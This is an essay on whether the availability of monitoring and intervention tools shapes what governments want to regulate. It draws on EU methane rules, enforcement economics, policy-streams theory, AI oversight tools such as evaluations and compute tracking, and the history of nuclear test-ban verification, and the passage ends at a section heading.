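# How the availability of monitoring and intervention tools shapes regulatory intent

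## What does it mean for a tool to shape what a government wants to regulate?

Methane leaks from individual oil and gas sites went largely unmeasured until infrared imaging from satellites made them visible. The European Union followed with import rules in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024), which requires importers of oil, gas and coal to report how producers measure and limit their methane emissions.

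On one reading of that sequence, the instrument helped to produce the rule. A government can enforce rules only about things it can observe and change, so its means of doing so may influence which rules it wants. Applied to speed limits, the claim is that a government without radar guns, or anything like them, would have wanted a different limit, or none. This goes further than saying that a speed limit works better once the police have radar guns, which hardly anyone would deny.

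The methane case is the first example in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026), an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, a founder of Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. Steinhardt urges technically skilled people to build instruments for overseeing AI instead of moving into policy jobs. Steinhardt argues that measurement makes conduct visible and lets others hold people accountable for it, and that falling costs make good conduct affordable. The essay splits these two mechanisms into five roles that a technology can play.

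| Role | Older example | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orient strategy: show what is happening and how fast | Long-running records of temperature and carbon dioxide | Tracking how long a task an AI system can finish alone |
| Shift incentives: expose one actor's conduct to the public | Satellite images that tie a leak to its operator | Public scores for deception or flattery |
| Enable governance: give regulators a repeatable measurement | The chassis dynamometer, which imitates road resistance indoors, for US fuel economy standards | Standard tests of AI systems; accounting of computing power |
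| Shift equilibria: make the better practice the cheap default | Wind and solar power; pasteurised milk | Cheap testing of AI systems that act on their own |
| Dissolve trade-offs: remove a cost that made people resist | Electric cars, which cut emissions without giving up convenience | Audits that do not expose a company's secrets |

In his essay, Steinhardt mostly discusses what a government can get done and more or less takes the wish to regulate as given. He argues that voters and policymakers already want AI rules but lack measurement, cheap testing and well-specified options. A reader commented that governance often follows costs and available means, so the availability of mechanisms for observing and intervening could determine what governments intend. Tools would then create political will as well as make existing will more effective. The reader added that the influence can also run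 the other way, since a government with foresight can fund, encourage or require work on a tool that does not exist yet. Costs in this argument include more than money, so a monitoring scheme that invades privacy has a high cost to a government even if the equipment is cheap.

The comment is a few sentences long and offers no evidence, so it is best read as a conjecture. Steinhardt's cases don't test it, because in nearly all of them a useful technology arrived and the outcome improved. The direction of the effect is also unclear. Another reader pointed out that once wind and solar power became cheap, the shift to clean energy depended less on political will. A good enough tool might therefore leave a government with less reason to regulate.

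### Detectors, effectors and the dial

Political scientists had terms for this long before AI. Hood (1983), in *Tools of Government*, divided a government's tools into those for acting on the world and those for getting information. The scheme came from engineering. According to All Souls College's *Christopher Hood* (2025), a memorial booklet, Hood studied under Andrew Dunsire, who had an engineering background, and learned to see government as a control system with a director, detectors and effectors. In a heating system, the dial setting is the director, the thermometer is the detector and the boiler is the effector.

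Hood and Helen Margetts later defined detectors as "all the instruments government uses for taking in information", and effectors as the tools it uses to try to affect the outside world. By these definitions, a tax inspector is a detector and a subsidy is an effector. Depaoli, Sorrentino and De Marco (2019), in *Social and ethical shifts in the digital age*, list four resources that both kinds of tool rely on: a central place in information networks, legal authority, money, and organisation (people, buildings, equipment).

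The conjecture about intent concerns only technology. A *monitoring tool* is a technical means of observing what a regulated person, company or system does, such as a seismometer, an emissions sensor or a test of an AI model. An *intervention tool* is a technical means of changing or stopping what they do, such as a filter, a lock or a shutdown mechanism. A fine is an effector in Hood's sense but not an intervention tool. Some devices are both monitoring and intervention tools, such as a speed camera that drivers can see. Margetts spoke in a lecture of "detectors doubling up as effectors" (notes published by ICTlogy, 2007).

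*Regulatory intent* means what a government sets out to regulate, how strictly, when and by what kind of rule, as shown in bills, laws, negotiating positions and official statements. Defining it by documents avoids guesswork about what ministers privately want. Under this definition, a failed bill counts as evidence of intent even though it never became law.

As Depaoli and colleagues read them, Hood and Margetts mostly take a government's goals as given and ask which tools suit them. On this view, new technology changes the cost and practicality of different actions, and it has changed detectors more than effectors, but the basic toolkit stays the same. Depaoli and colleagues contrast this with Mireille Hildebrandt's view that technology is never a neutral instrument. She wants to judge a device by everything it makes possible, including uses that nobody planned. The conjecture that available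 tools shape regulatory intent can hold only if Hildebrandt is at least partly right, because it assumes that tools can influence a government's goals.

In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) describes how some local authorities have used predictive software to estimate how many children in their area are at risk of abuse or neglect, which helps them plan services. Margetts expects authorities to ask next which children are at risk. An authority that first wanted a budget forecast could come to want to score individual families because the software made that possible.

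There are also good reasons to doubt that the available tools always shape what a government wants to regulate. Colin Scott, in *Regulating the Public Sector*, notes that scholars of regulation have long seen governments adopt standards without adequate means of enforcing them. His account of how control systems are divided suggests one explanation. A legislature may set the standard, an agency monitor it and a court correct breaches, and these bodies are unlikely to think alike about the objective. Those who set the standard may not know what the monitoring tools can do. In AI, *Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical research in support of regulation, finds a gap between the technical foundations that regulators assume they have and the ones that exist. So the strongest version of the conjecture, that governments want only what they can enforce, is false. It is still unclear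 how much tools affect regulatory intent, and which part of it they affect.

### Whether, what, how strictly and by what kind of rule

A new sensor might lead a government to regulate a harm it had left alone. If the government already meant to act, the sensor might change only the target, perhaps to a *proxy*, which is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what the government cares about. The sensor might also allow a tighter limit on the same target, or change the form of the rule. Where regulators cannot measure a result, they can still use a *management-based rule*, which requires a company to plan, document and review its own risk controls. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the rest.

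The methane law's treatment of coal shows this unusually well. In an underground mine, most of the gas leaves through ventilation and drainage systems, where instruments can measure it continuously. At a surface mine, it spreads over a wide area and is hard to measure. The European Union therefore requires continuous measurement at underground ventilation shafts but lets surface mines calculate their emissions from the gas content of the coal. The law also phases out venting (releasing the gas) and flaring (burning it off) at active underground mines. For surface mines, its preamble states that technology currently limits what operators can do to cut emissions, and calls for detailed monitoring to support research into better methods.

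Here the state of the tools seems to have affected how strict the rule is and what form it takes. It did not determine whether mines were regulated, since the law covers both kinds. The effect on strictness is uncertain, because underground mines also emitted about five times as much methane in 2019 (828 kilotonnes against 166), which is reason enough to regulate them more strictly.

The same preamble suggests that having the tools available does not always lead to rules. Before 2024 no EU-wide law specifically limited methane from coal, although a wide range of technologies for reducing it already existed. Adequate equipment for measuring methane from surface mines also existed, but operators rarely used it.

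In AI policy, people already reason openly from the available tools to the aims of regulation. Koonin (2026) treats the difficulty of verification (checking, without relying on trust alone, that a party is keeping to a rule or agreement) as one of the limits on any workable policy, and uses it to argue about what to regulate. Koonin considers rules on the domestic use of AI broadly feasible, but sees much less room for rules on the worldwide development of the most capable systems. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from a similar shortage of means but apply it mainly to when governments should regulate, arguing that they should avoid overregulating in the short term and build up their own capacity in the meantime.

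### Three readings of one sequence

When a tool appears and a rule follows, the tool may have changed what the government wanted to regulate. Or the government may already have had that aim and brought about the tool, either with public money or through a technology-forcing rule, which requires a result that no available technology can yet deliver at acceptable cost. A shock, such as an accident, a war or an alarming scientific finding, may also have produced both the aim and the tool. In that case, the government might have had much the same aim without the tool.

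In Steinhardt's account of methane regulation, the monitoring tool came before the rules, and the EU is described as requiring "satellite-verified standards" for imports. EUR-Lex's *Reducing methane emissions in the energy sector* describes a somewhat different requirement: importers must show that their producers follow monitoring, reporting and verification rules equivalent to the EU's own. The law separately requires the EU to set up a global monitoring tool that uses satellites, so in this case the aim seems to have come before the tool.

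The dates are also consistent with this. The European Commission signalled action on methane from energy in December 2019. In October 2020 it adopted a methane strategy, and the European Union and its partners founded an observatory to collect emissions data from around the world. The law's official reasons include the lack of accurate data on emissions abroad, but they begin with the climate science, including the finding that methane's greenhouse effect over 20 years is more than 80 times that of carbon dioxide. Concern about warming could have driven both the spending on instruments and the demand for rules. Under the law, the monitoring tool is expected to draw on existing satellite programmes, and knowing about those programmes may well have made lawmakers bolder. The record would also fit a loop in which crude measurements raise concern, which leads to funding for better measurements.

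Three kinds of evidence help to separate the readings, though each can mislead.

Comparing dates is a first test of whether a tool changed an aim, because the tool must have worked, at a price a regulator or company could afford, before officials wanted the rule. The first laboratory demonstration is therefore too early to count as the tool's date. The law's adoption is usually too late to date the intent, and a first bill or strategy paper is closer. The order of events can still mislead, because an inventor who expects a rule may build the device before anyone proposes it, in which case the expected rule led to the tool.

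The reasons officials give in preambles, impact assessments and speeches can show whether lawmakers had the tool in mind. A minister's statement that "we can now check this, so we should require it" is far stronger evidence for the conjecture than a mention of the tool in a list of enforcement methods. Claims that something is not feasible deserve more suspicion, because officials also use them to refuse politely. Such claims are more believable if the same officials change their position once the tool becomes available.

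Comparing places with and without a tool gives the strongest evidence of whether it shaped what governments wanted to regulate, but this evidence is also the hardest to get. If places that faced the same harm without the tool wanted the same rule, the tool probably made little difference to intent. Places that had the tool and never wanted the rule are just as informative, though enthusiasts for technology tend to leave them out. These comparisons are usually hard to interpret because places with better instruments are often richer or were already more worried about the harm, and either could explain a difference in intent.

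In November 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay the start of methane rules for fossil fuel imports from January 2027 to January 2029. Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026) attributes the delay to disruption from the war with Iran, after pressure from governments including France and the United States. Satellites had not become any worse at finding leaks, but the means of checking still had some relevance. The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* reports that a review due by January 2028 will assess whether there are enough independent assessors to check companies' emissions reports.

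### What a regulator can see and change in AI

Arguments about AI rules lean on a handful of technical terms, and each one marks something that a government might observe or control.

A *model*, the core of an AI system, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. That behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the weights using huge amounts of data, rather than from code that programmers write line by line.

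*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Steinhardt cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. This growth rate helps predict how soon new models will cross any fixed legal threshold. Methods for tracking large training runs are still at an early stage.

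A *model evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Good ones take a lot of work. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, often spends person-months on a single set. A reader of *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* objected that testing behaviour doesn't show whether people can trace or contest a model's reasoning. In the reader's own trials, two models gave clear answers but offered almost no way to do either. A model's explanation of its answer is just more generated text, so a regulator who collects such explanations may get only the appearance of accountability.

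An *AI chip* is a processor designed to perform huge numbers of these operations at once. Developers of the largest models need many thousands of them. Governments can count and control chips because they are physical goods that pass through few hands. *The AI regulator's toolbox* describes a register of the biggest owners, with Nvidia declaring its buyers and Amazon's cloud business declaring who rents from it. It also covers bans on sales to certain countries and safeguards built into the hardware that could help verify a future treaty.

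A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall these copies or shut them down with a mechanism on its own servers.

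## How could a new tool change a government's aims?

Economists, political scientists and legal scholars have described at least five ways a new tool might lead a government to want a different rule. Few of them wrote specifically about tools, so applying their arguments to a sensor or a filter sometimes takes an extra step.

### When checking gets cheaper

The simplest mechanism is price. In an invented example, a government is considering a rule for 1,000 firms. Compliance would cost each firm 10 and prevent harm worth 15, and the maximum fine is 40. A firm that ignores the rule pays the fine only if an inspector checks it, so it compares the cost of complying with the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. If inspectors check a quarter of the firms at random, the expected fine is 0.25 × 40 = 10, just enough to make firms comply.

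When every firm complies, the rule prevents 15,000 of harm at a cost of 10,000, a gain of 5,000 before the government pays for its 250 checks. At 30 per check, the inspections cost 7,500 and the rule leaves society 2,500 worse off. If a new sensor cuts the price to 4, the inspections cost 1,000 and the rule produces a net gain of 4,000. The break-even price is 20 per check. A government that weighed costs against benefits would reject the rule before the sensor and want it afterwards, even though its concern about the harm had not changed.

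The sensor cuts the price of a check from 30 to 4, but this changes whether the rule is worth having only if the harm it prevents per firm is between 11 and 17.5. A rule that prevented harm of 20 per firm would be worth having even at the old price, and one that prevented only 10.5 would not be worth having even at the new price. The figure for a check also includes the harm from exposing any private data or trade secrets, or military secrets in arms control.

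The economist Gary Becker worked out the general version. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how many offences a society should permit, given that catching people costs money. He added up the losses as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

where O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p the chance of conviction and f the punishment. The last term is the social cost of punishing people. For a fine, b is zero because the money only changes hands, while for prison it is above one because others pay for the guards and the buildings. Technology enters through C. Becker's examples were fingerprinting, wiretapping, computers and lie detectors.

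Better technology does not necessarily lead to more checking. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* concludes that better police technology lowers the ideal punishment but may or may not raise the ideal chance of conviction. Cheaper detection makes it easier to catch more people, but it also makes each remaining offence less expensive to deal with, which weakens the case for preventing it. Becker thought this analysis might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved.

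Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, considered rules that punish people only when they fall short of a standard of behaviour. They showed that the best standard is laxer when enforcement costs money than when it is free. Slightly relaxing the standard that would be best under free enforcement does very little net harm, because the people it newly permits to act gain almost as much as others lose. The laxer standard is also cheaper to enforce. A cheaper detector could therefore justify a stricter standard, as well as better compliance with the old one.

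A heavier fine can replace a better tool, which weakens the cost argument. In the invented example, a maximum fine of 60 would let the government break even at the old price of 30 per check. A maximum of 100 would require only 100 checks and leave a gain of 2,000 without a sensor. Polinsky and Shavell argue more generally that if a fine is below what offenders can pay, the government can raise it and spend less on detection while keeping the expected fine the same. People who are indifferent to risk then behave as before, and the government saves money. Becker pointed out that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish convicted criminals severely while catching rather few. Those governments wanted the laws even though they had poor means of detection.

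But fines have limits, so tools matter again. Offenders cannot pay more than they own, and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is too harsh. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, added that severe penalties for small offences remove the reason not to commit large ones. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well take $5,000. Garoupa's (1997) survey, *The Theory of Optimal Law Enforcement*, reports that much of the work after Becker tried to show why his case for the largest possible fine may fail.

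A second problem is that Becker was mainly asking what a government should do, and real governments may not make these calculations. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies had no criterion for how much to enforce. The US Secret Service reported that counterfeit money had cost the public about $1.7 million in the fiscal year 1967, and it spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing it. That spending may have kept losses low, but Stigler thought the agency should have asked whether another dollar of enforcement would prevent a dollar of loss. If specialised agencies did not make this comparison, it seems optimistic to expect legislatures to revise their aims whenever the price of a check falls.

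### Proposals that are ready in time

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) starts from the familiar difficulty that policymakers face far more problems than they have the attention or resources to handle. Because governments can't weigh every possible rule, a new tool might matter more by getting a proposal considered at all than by changing the balance of costs.

John Kingdon, a political scientist, studied how such lists form in the US federal government. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon interviewed more than 240 participants, mostly about transport and health. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he distinguished three largely separate "streams": problems, proposals and politics. Researchers, officials, congressional staff and lobbyists float proposals, criticise them and combine them,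 often for years. Kingdon compared this process to natural selection in a "policy primeval soup", according to extracts from his work on the University of Utah's page *Garbage Can*. Technical feasibility is one of the conditions for survival. Specialists drop ideas they don't think would work in practice, along with ideas that offend their values or would cost too much.

Timing affects whether a new tool changes a government's aims. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast quick shifts in political attention with the slow production of solutions. Many opportunities for major change arise, but most close before anyone can use them. After a chemical leak, for example, ministers might have a few months in which voters and colleagues will support a new law. An official who already has a tested sensor and a draft clause has a large advantage over one who needs five years of research. Having the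 sensor ready therefore helps determine which action the government decides it wants in response to the leak.

Kingdon took part of this from Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*. They had studied universities, which they called "organized anarchies" because people's preferences are unclear, nobody fully understands how the place works, and participants come and go. In such an organisation, an occasion for a decision is like a rubbish bin into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Some of these are "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Levine, in *In defense of institutions as "garbage cans"*, imagines a professor who always argues for a new post. The professor could present it as the answer to falling enrolment one year and to poor teaching the next.

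In the garbage can model, a monitoring tool can exist well before anyone has the problem that a government later uses it to address. Scientists may build a satellite to study the atmosphere, and officials may later see it as an answer to a question about gas imports. Cohen and his co-authors went further, suggesting that an organisation often does not know what the question is until it knows the answer. This is close to the claim that tools shape intent, though they based it on observing universities, not legislatures.

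Kingdon's version supports a weaker claim. He treated selecting proposals and recognizing problems as separate processes, so a feasible proposal could change what a government does about pollution without changing how much it cares about pollution. The processes aren't completely separate, because Mucciaroni cites Kingdon's view that a problem, an available solution and a favourable political climate must come together, which implies that an issue with no workable solution will tend to stall. But "technical feasibility" covers much more than devices, including proposals such as a new formula for paying hospitals.

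Kingdon's framework is hard to refute because, once a law has passed, an observer can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the framework as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. A new tool might have its largest effect in such cases, since people may come to understand the problem as whatever the tool counts. To show this, a researcher would need records of how officials described the problem before they had the tool.

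### What the rule can ask for

A government that has decided to act must still decide what to demand. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule tells firms which equipment or method to use. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule relies on the firm's own plans and records.

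The choice between requiring a method and requiring a result depends largely on whether the regulator can measure the result, and also on how similar the firms are. One piece of equipment may suit firms that run much the same machines. If the firms differ, a single method will suit some of them badly, and a rule about results works better, provided somebody can measure the results.

| | The regulator can measure the result | The regulator cannot measure the result |
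|---|---|---|
| **Firms are similar** | Technology-based or performance-based rule | Technology-based rule |
| **Firms differ** | Performance-based rule | Management-based rule |

Coglianese and Lazer's case studies include food safety. An inspector can't test every piece of meat for bacteria, and food plants differ widely, so a regulator may require each plant to identify the points where contamination could enter, control them and keep records. A fast, cheap test for bacteria would make it more attractive to set a limit on contamination instead.

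Polinsky and Shavell reach a related conclusion about fines. A regulator could fine a firm for every discharge of waste according to the harm done, which requires knowing only the harm. Or it could fine only firms that had no good excuse, which also requires knowing what it would have cost them to take the waste to a disposal site. The information the regulator can get therefore limits which rule it can apply.

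Many AI rules belong in the bottom right of the table. The form of a rule affects how much a government commits to achieving. A government that sets a limit on bacteria has promised a result. If it instead requires firms to plan, it has promised only a process, and a firm may complete the paperwork while the harm continues.

The framework has the same limitation as Becker's model when used as evidence about intent. Coglianese and Lazer describe when each kind of rule makes sense, but regulators may choose a rule for other reasons, such as industry lobbying for flexibility. A few years later, Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, still found relatively few empirical studies of how management-based approaches had worked.

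Management-based rules still require monitoring. Coglianese and Lazer note that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and that "good management" is ambiguous. A regulator who cannot measure contamination will struggle to tell a good prevention plan from a bad but well-written one.

### Redesigning what the government regulates

The arguments so far concern what a government can see of an activity as it is. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, argued that the government can also change the activity to make it easier to see. In *The Laws of Cyberspace* (1998), he described four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the way a place or a piece of software is built. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* illustrates architecture with speed bumps, which make it uncomfortable to drive over 25 miles an hour, where a sign only tells drivers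 the limit. Tien writes in *Architectural Regulation and Social Norms* that law usually acts after someone has misbehaved, whereas architecture constrains them at the time.

*Code Version 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) argues that the internet has no fixed nature, only the software and hardware that people have given it. Lessig was replying to the many early users who believed that governments could not control it. The basic protocols, which move data between computers, made conduct hard to trace, but Lessig's Harvard Magazine essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* points out that engineers can add other layers on top of them. Businesses were already doing so. A company that wants to sell online has its own reasons to find out who its customers are, and once it can identify them, a government can require it to use that information.

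Stanford University's *Regulation by Code* (2010), a summary of Lessig's book, says that a government can use software to trace people itself, or press companies and internet providers to make their users more traceable. One of Lessig's examples is CALEA, a US law that requires phone companies to keep their networks open to police wiretaps. Stanford University's *Lessig's Thesis* explains that internet calls are harder to tap than calls on traditional lines, so a change in technology threatened a power the police already had.

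CALEA also exposes a gap in this argument as an explanation of intent. The US government wanted to tap phones before it required networks that made tapping possible. Its aim led to the tool, so the case provides little evidence about whether tools create aims. The tool comes first only in the commercial half of Lessig's account, where companies build ways to identify people for their own purposes and governments later find a use for them.

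Redesign can also fail for practical reasons. Users who can read and alter the software can remove the control, which is why the Stanford summary describes open code as less regulable than closed code. AI models with open weights pose much the same problem. Architecture is also bad at making exceptions; speed bumps, for example, slow down ambulances as well as other vehicles.

### People who gain from a tool

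People whose careers or companies depend on a particular way of regulating can be expected to argue for it. Voß and Simons (2014), in *Instrument constituencies and the supply side of policy innovation*, call such a group an "instrument constituency". They studied emissions trading, in which companies must hold a permit for each tonne they emit and can buy and sell the permits. They found that supporters promised both that the scheme would achieve its public purpose and that it would create new positions for the people involved. The group and the instrument sustain each other as governments adopt the instrument more widely.

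The members of an instrument constituency need not agree about much. In a passage quoted by Hudson, in *Instrument Constituencies*, Voß and Simons explain that overlapping practices hold such a group together more than shared convictions do. An economist may like emissions trading because it should reduce pollution cheaply, a broker because it creates something to trade, and a maker of sensors because emissions have to be measured. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015), in *Who Is a Stream?*, connect this to Kingdon's streams by identifying the people behind each one. Instrument constituencies promote solutions, while communities of experts define problems and coalitions of advocates fight the political battles.

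Applying this to monitoring tools takes an extra step, because emissions trading is a policy design, while a sensor is equipment that many policies could use. Its maker might sell it to the industry without ever asking for a rule. Still, the mechanism seems plausible wherever a rule would create most of the demand. Steinhardt's role at Transluce fits the pattern, though that is no reason to think his arguments for building AI oversight tools are wrong.

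Other interests push in the opposite direction. Stigler observed that regulated businesses may lobby to limit a regulator's budget and can burden it with costly work that forces it to neglect other duties. A cheaper monitoring tool gives these businesses more reason to fear a rule, so it may increase opposition as well as support. Strong support for a law from suppliers is therefore weak evidence that they changed the government's aims. Auctions for renewable energy support, for example, spread across Europe with the help of a community of auction enthusiasts, but the cost of subsidies had also become politically important, and the European Union had changed its state aid rules.

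### Does political will come first?

Someone could accept most of this and still argue that voters, disasters or powerful interests first make governments want to regulate, and that governments then find or pay for the tools. On this view, a missing tool is usually a sign that nobody wanted the rule badly enough.

Stigler offers some support. He thought that poor enforcement often came from a failure to understand the problem, but he also gave what he called a wholly different reason, that the public may not want the authorities to enforce the law. If people decide that drinking or ordinary speeding is not a serious offence, legislators can cut the enforcement budget, which is easier than changing the statute. The agency would then have about as much capacity as the public wanted, but an outsider who saw too few inspectors and old equipment might conclude that a lack of tools was holding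 the government back.

A government may want a rule that it has never proposed. Stigler noted that employers and employees rarely write promises to be creative or noble into a contract, because nobody could enforce them. That doesn't mean employers have no interest in creativity. Officials may likewise leave a rule out of a bill because their advisers have told them it would be unenforceable. They would then show no sign of political will, even though a new tool might bring it out.

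The two sides do disagree about what should happen in particular cases:

| View | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | When checks become cheaper, governments adopt rules against middling harms and tighten some standards | Checks become much cheaper and nothing changes |
| Agenda | After a shock, governments favour proposals with tools that already work | They pass over ready proposals for untested ones |
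| Form | Better measurement turns duties to plan into limits on results | Duties to plan remain long after measurement becomes easy |
| Design | Rules follow where businesses have already made conduct traceable | Rules are just as common where conduct is hard to trace |
| Interests | Rules favour a tool whose makers lobbied for it over equally good rivals | Rules accept any adequate method, or the makers stayed out of the debate |
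| Political will first | Demand for a rule comes before spending on tools, and cheap tools lie idle where demand is weak | Officials who had shown no interest propose a rule soon after a tool becomes cheap, without any shock |

The prediction about design covers only the part of Lessig's argument in which the tool comes before the government's aim. Someone who thinks political will comes first would also expect governments to order redesigns.

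Under both the agenda view and the political view, a shock such as a chemical leak should lead to a law, so the passage of a law can't show which view is right. The views differ over what the law would contain. If political will almost entirely determines what governments aim for, two governments equally alarmed by similar leaks should want much the same rule, even if only one has a working sensor. If Kingdon is right about feasibility, the government with the sensor should be more likely to ask for a measured limit, and the other may settle for a plan.

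## Did the ability to detect cheating decide which weapons were banned?

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, which their scientists could not always tell apart from earthquakes. The three governments appear to have banned only the tests they could check.

Arms control should show the influence of monitoring tools more clearly than most areas of law, because cheating can do far more harm than it does under a littering ban, for example. A country that gives up a weapon while its rival secretly keeps it could lose a war. Officials also wrote down what they thought they could detect, and many of those papers are now public.

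### One explosion and a great many earthquakes

Public pressure for a ban grew from fear of fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion in the air. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a US hydrogen bomb exploded in March 1954 with almost twice the predicted force and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a test ban, but the Americans wanted a system of controls first and the Soviets wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out what could be detected before diplomats negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but then agreed.

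The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the technical side of the talks, Richards and Zavales (1996) explain why the experts had so much trouble with underground tests. Explosions in the air or the sea send out sound waves that instruments can detect far away, and those in the air also release radio signals and debris. An underground explosion deep enough to trap its debris can be detected only by its seismic waves, the vibrations that travel through the earth. The experts had data from only one such test, a 1.7-kiloton US explosion called Rainier (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

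They planned to identify tests by the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. Background vibration can hide that first movement when the event is small. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as strong as those from the Rainier test.

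The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which was meant to identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify, and estimates of how many there would be ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The experts did not agree on who could order a visit.

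US tests that October suggested that the network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* shows that when scientists from both sides reviewed the new measurements in late 1959, they split by nationality. The Americans used all the readings and concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Soviet scientists threw out readings from distances where seismic waves arrive weakly, fitted a different curve and got 3,000. No Soviet scientist defended the American seismograph, and no American criticised it. At this stage, each government's aims seem to have influenced what its scientists believed the tools could do, which is the reverse of tools shaping intent.

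### What a seismometer can tell about a bomb

Seismologists describe the strength of a signal by its magnitude, a scale on which one extra unit means ten times as much ground movement. For Balapan, part of the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, later research found that

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the explosion's yield in kilotons. The formula for the US test site in Nevada is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

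| Yield | Magnitude at Balapan | Magnitude in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 |

The same bomb produces different seismic signals depending on the rock around the explosion and along the path of the waves. Nobody understood this well in 1960, when the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts thought that magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Richards and Zavales estimate that it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the Soviet site. Moscow accepted the threshold on condition that both sides also paused smaller tests. It did not know that the threshold would have restricted Soviet testing much more than American testing.

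In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, described how a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over a wider surface and the rock springs back instead of breaking, so it passes on much weaker seismic waves. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, or about 2.5 units of magnitude. A 150-kiloton explosion at Balapan would then register at about magnitude 3.6, well below an ordinary one-kiloton test.

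The Soviet delegation asked why a country serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory but gave a smaller factor. Digging the cavity was also hard. In 1962 the US government planned one for a test of just 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started construction.

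### Paying for detection before there was a treaty

Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve detection. In March 1959 the panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. Until then, national support for seismology in the United States was about $0.7 million a year. The Department of Defense started this programme, Project Vela, on 2 September 1959. According to the National Academies, its aims were to detect smaller explosions, tell them from earthquakes and develop methods of on-site inspection. Richards and Zavales report that the government spent at the level the panel recommended.

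Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States. Their earthquake records gave important support to the theory of plate tectonics. They also helped seismologists find a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes than the direction of first movement. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the earth's interior, the earthquake usually sends much stronger waves along the surface. One US explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong interior waves would have had about 6.1. But this method arrived too late for the talks of 1958 to 1963.

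In this case the aim came before the tool. An early paper on the programme, *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, describes a US policy of signing a test ban only if "an effective control system" could police it. The government wanted a ban, or at least the ability to accept one, and paid for the missing instruments. Better seismology would also reveal more about Soviet weapons, which gave the government a reason to pay for it regardless of a treaty.

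Once Vela was running, its results influenced what the government asked for. US officials had assumed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data lowered the estimate to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. In August 1962 the United States and Britain said they would accept fewer than the 12 to 20 inspections a year they had wanted before.

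### Three inspections or seven

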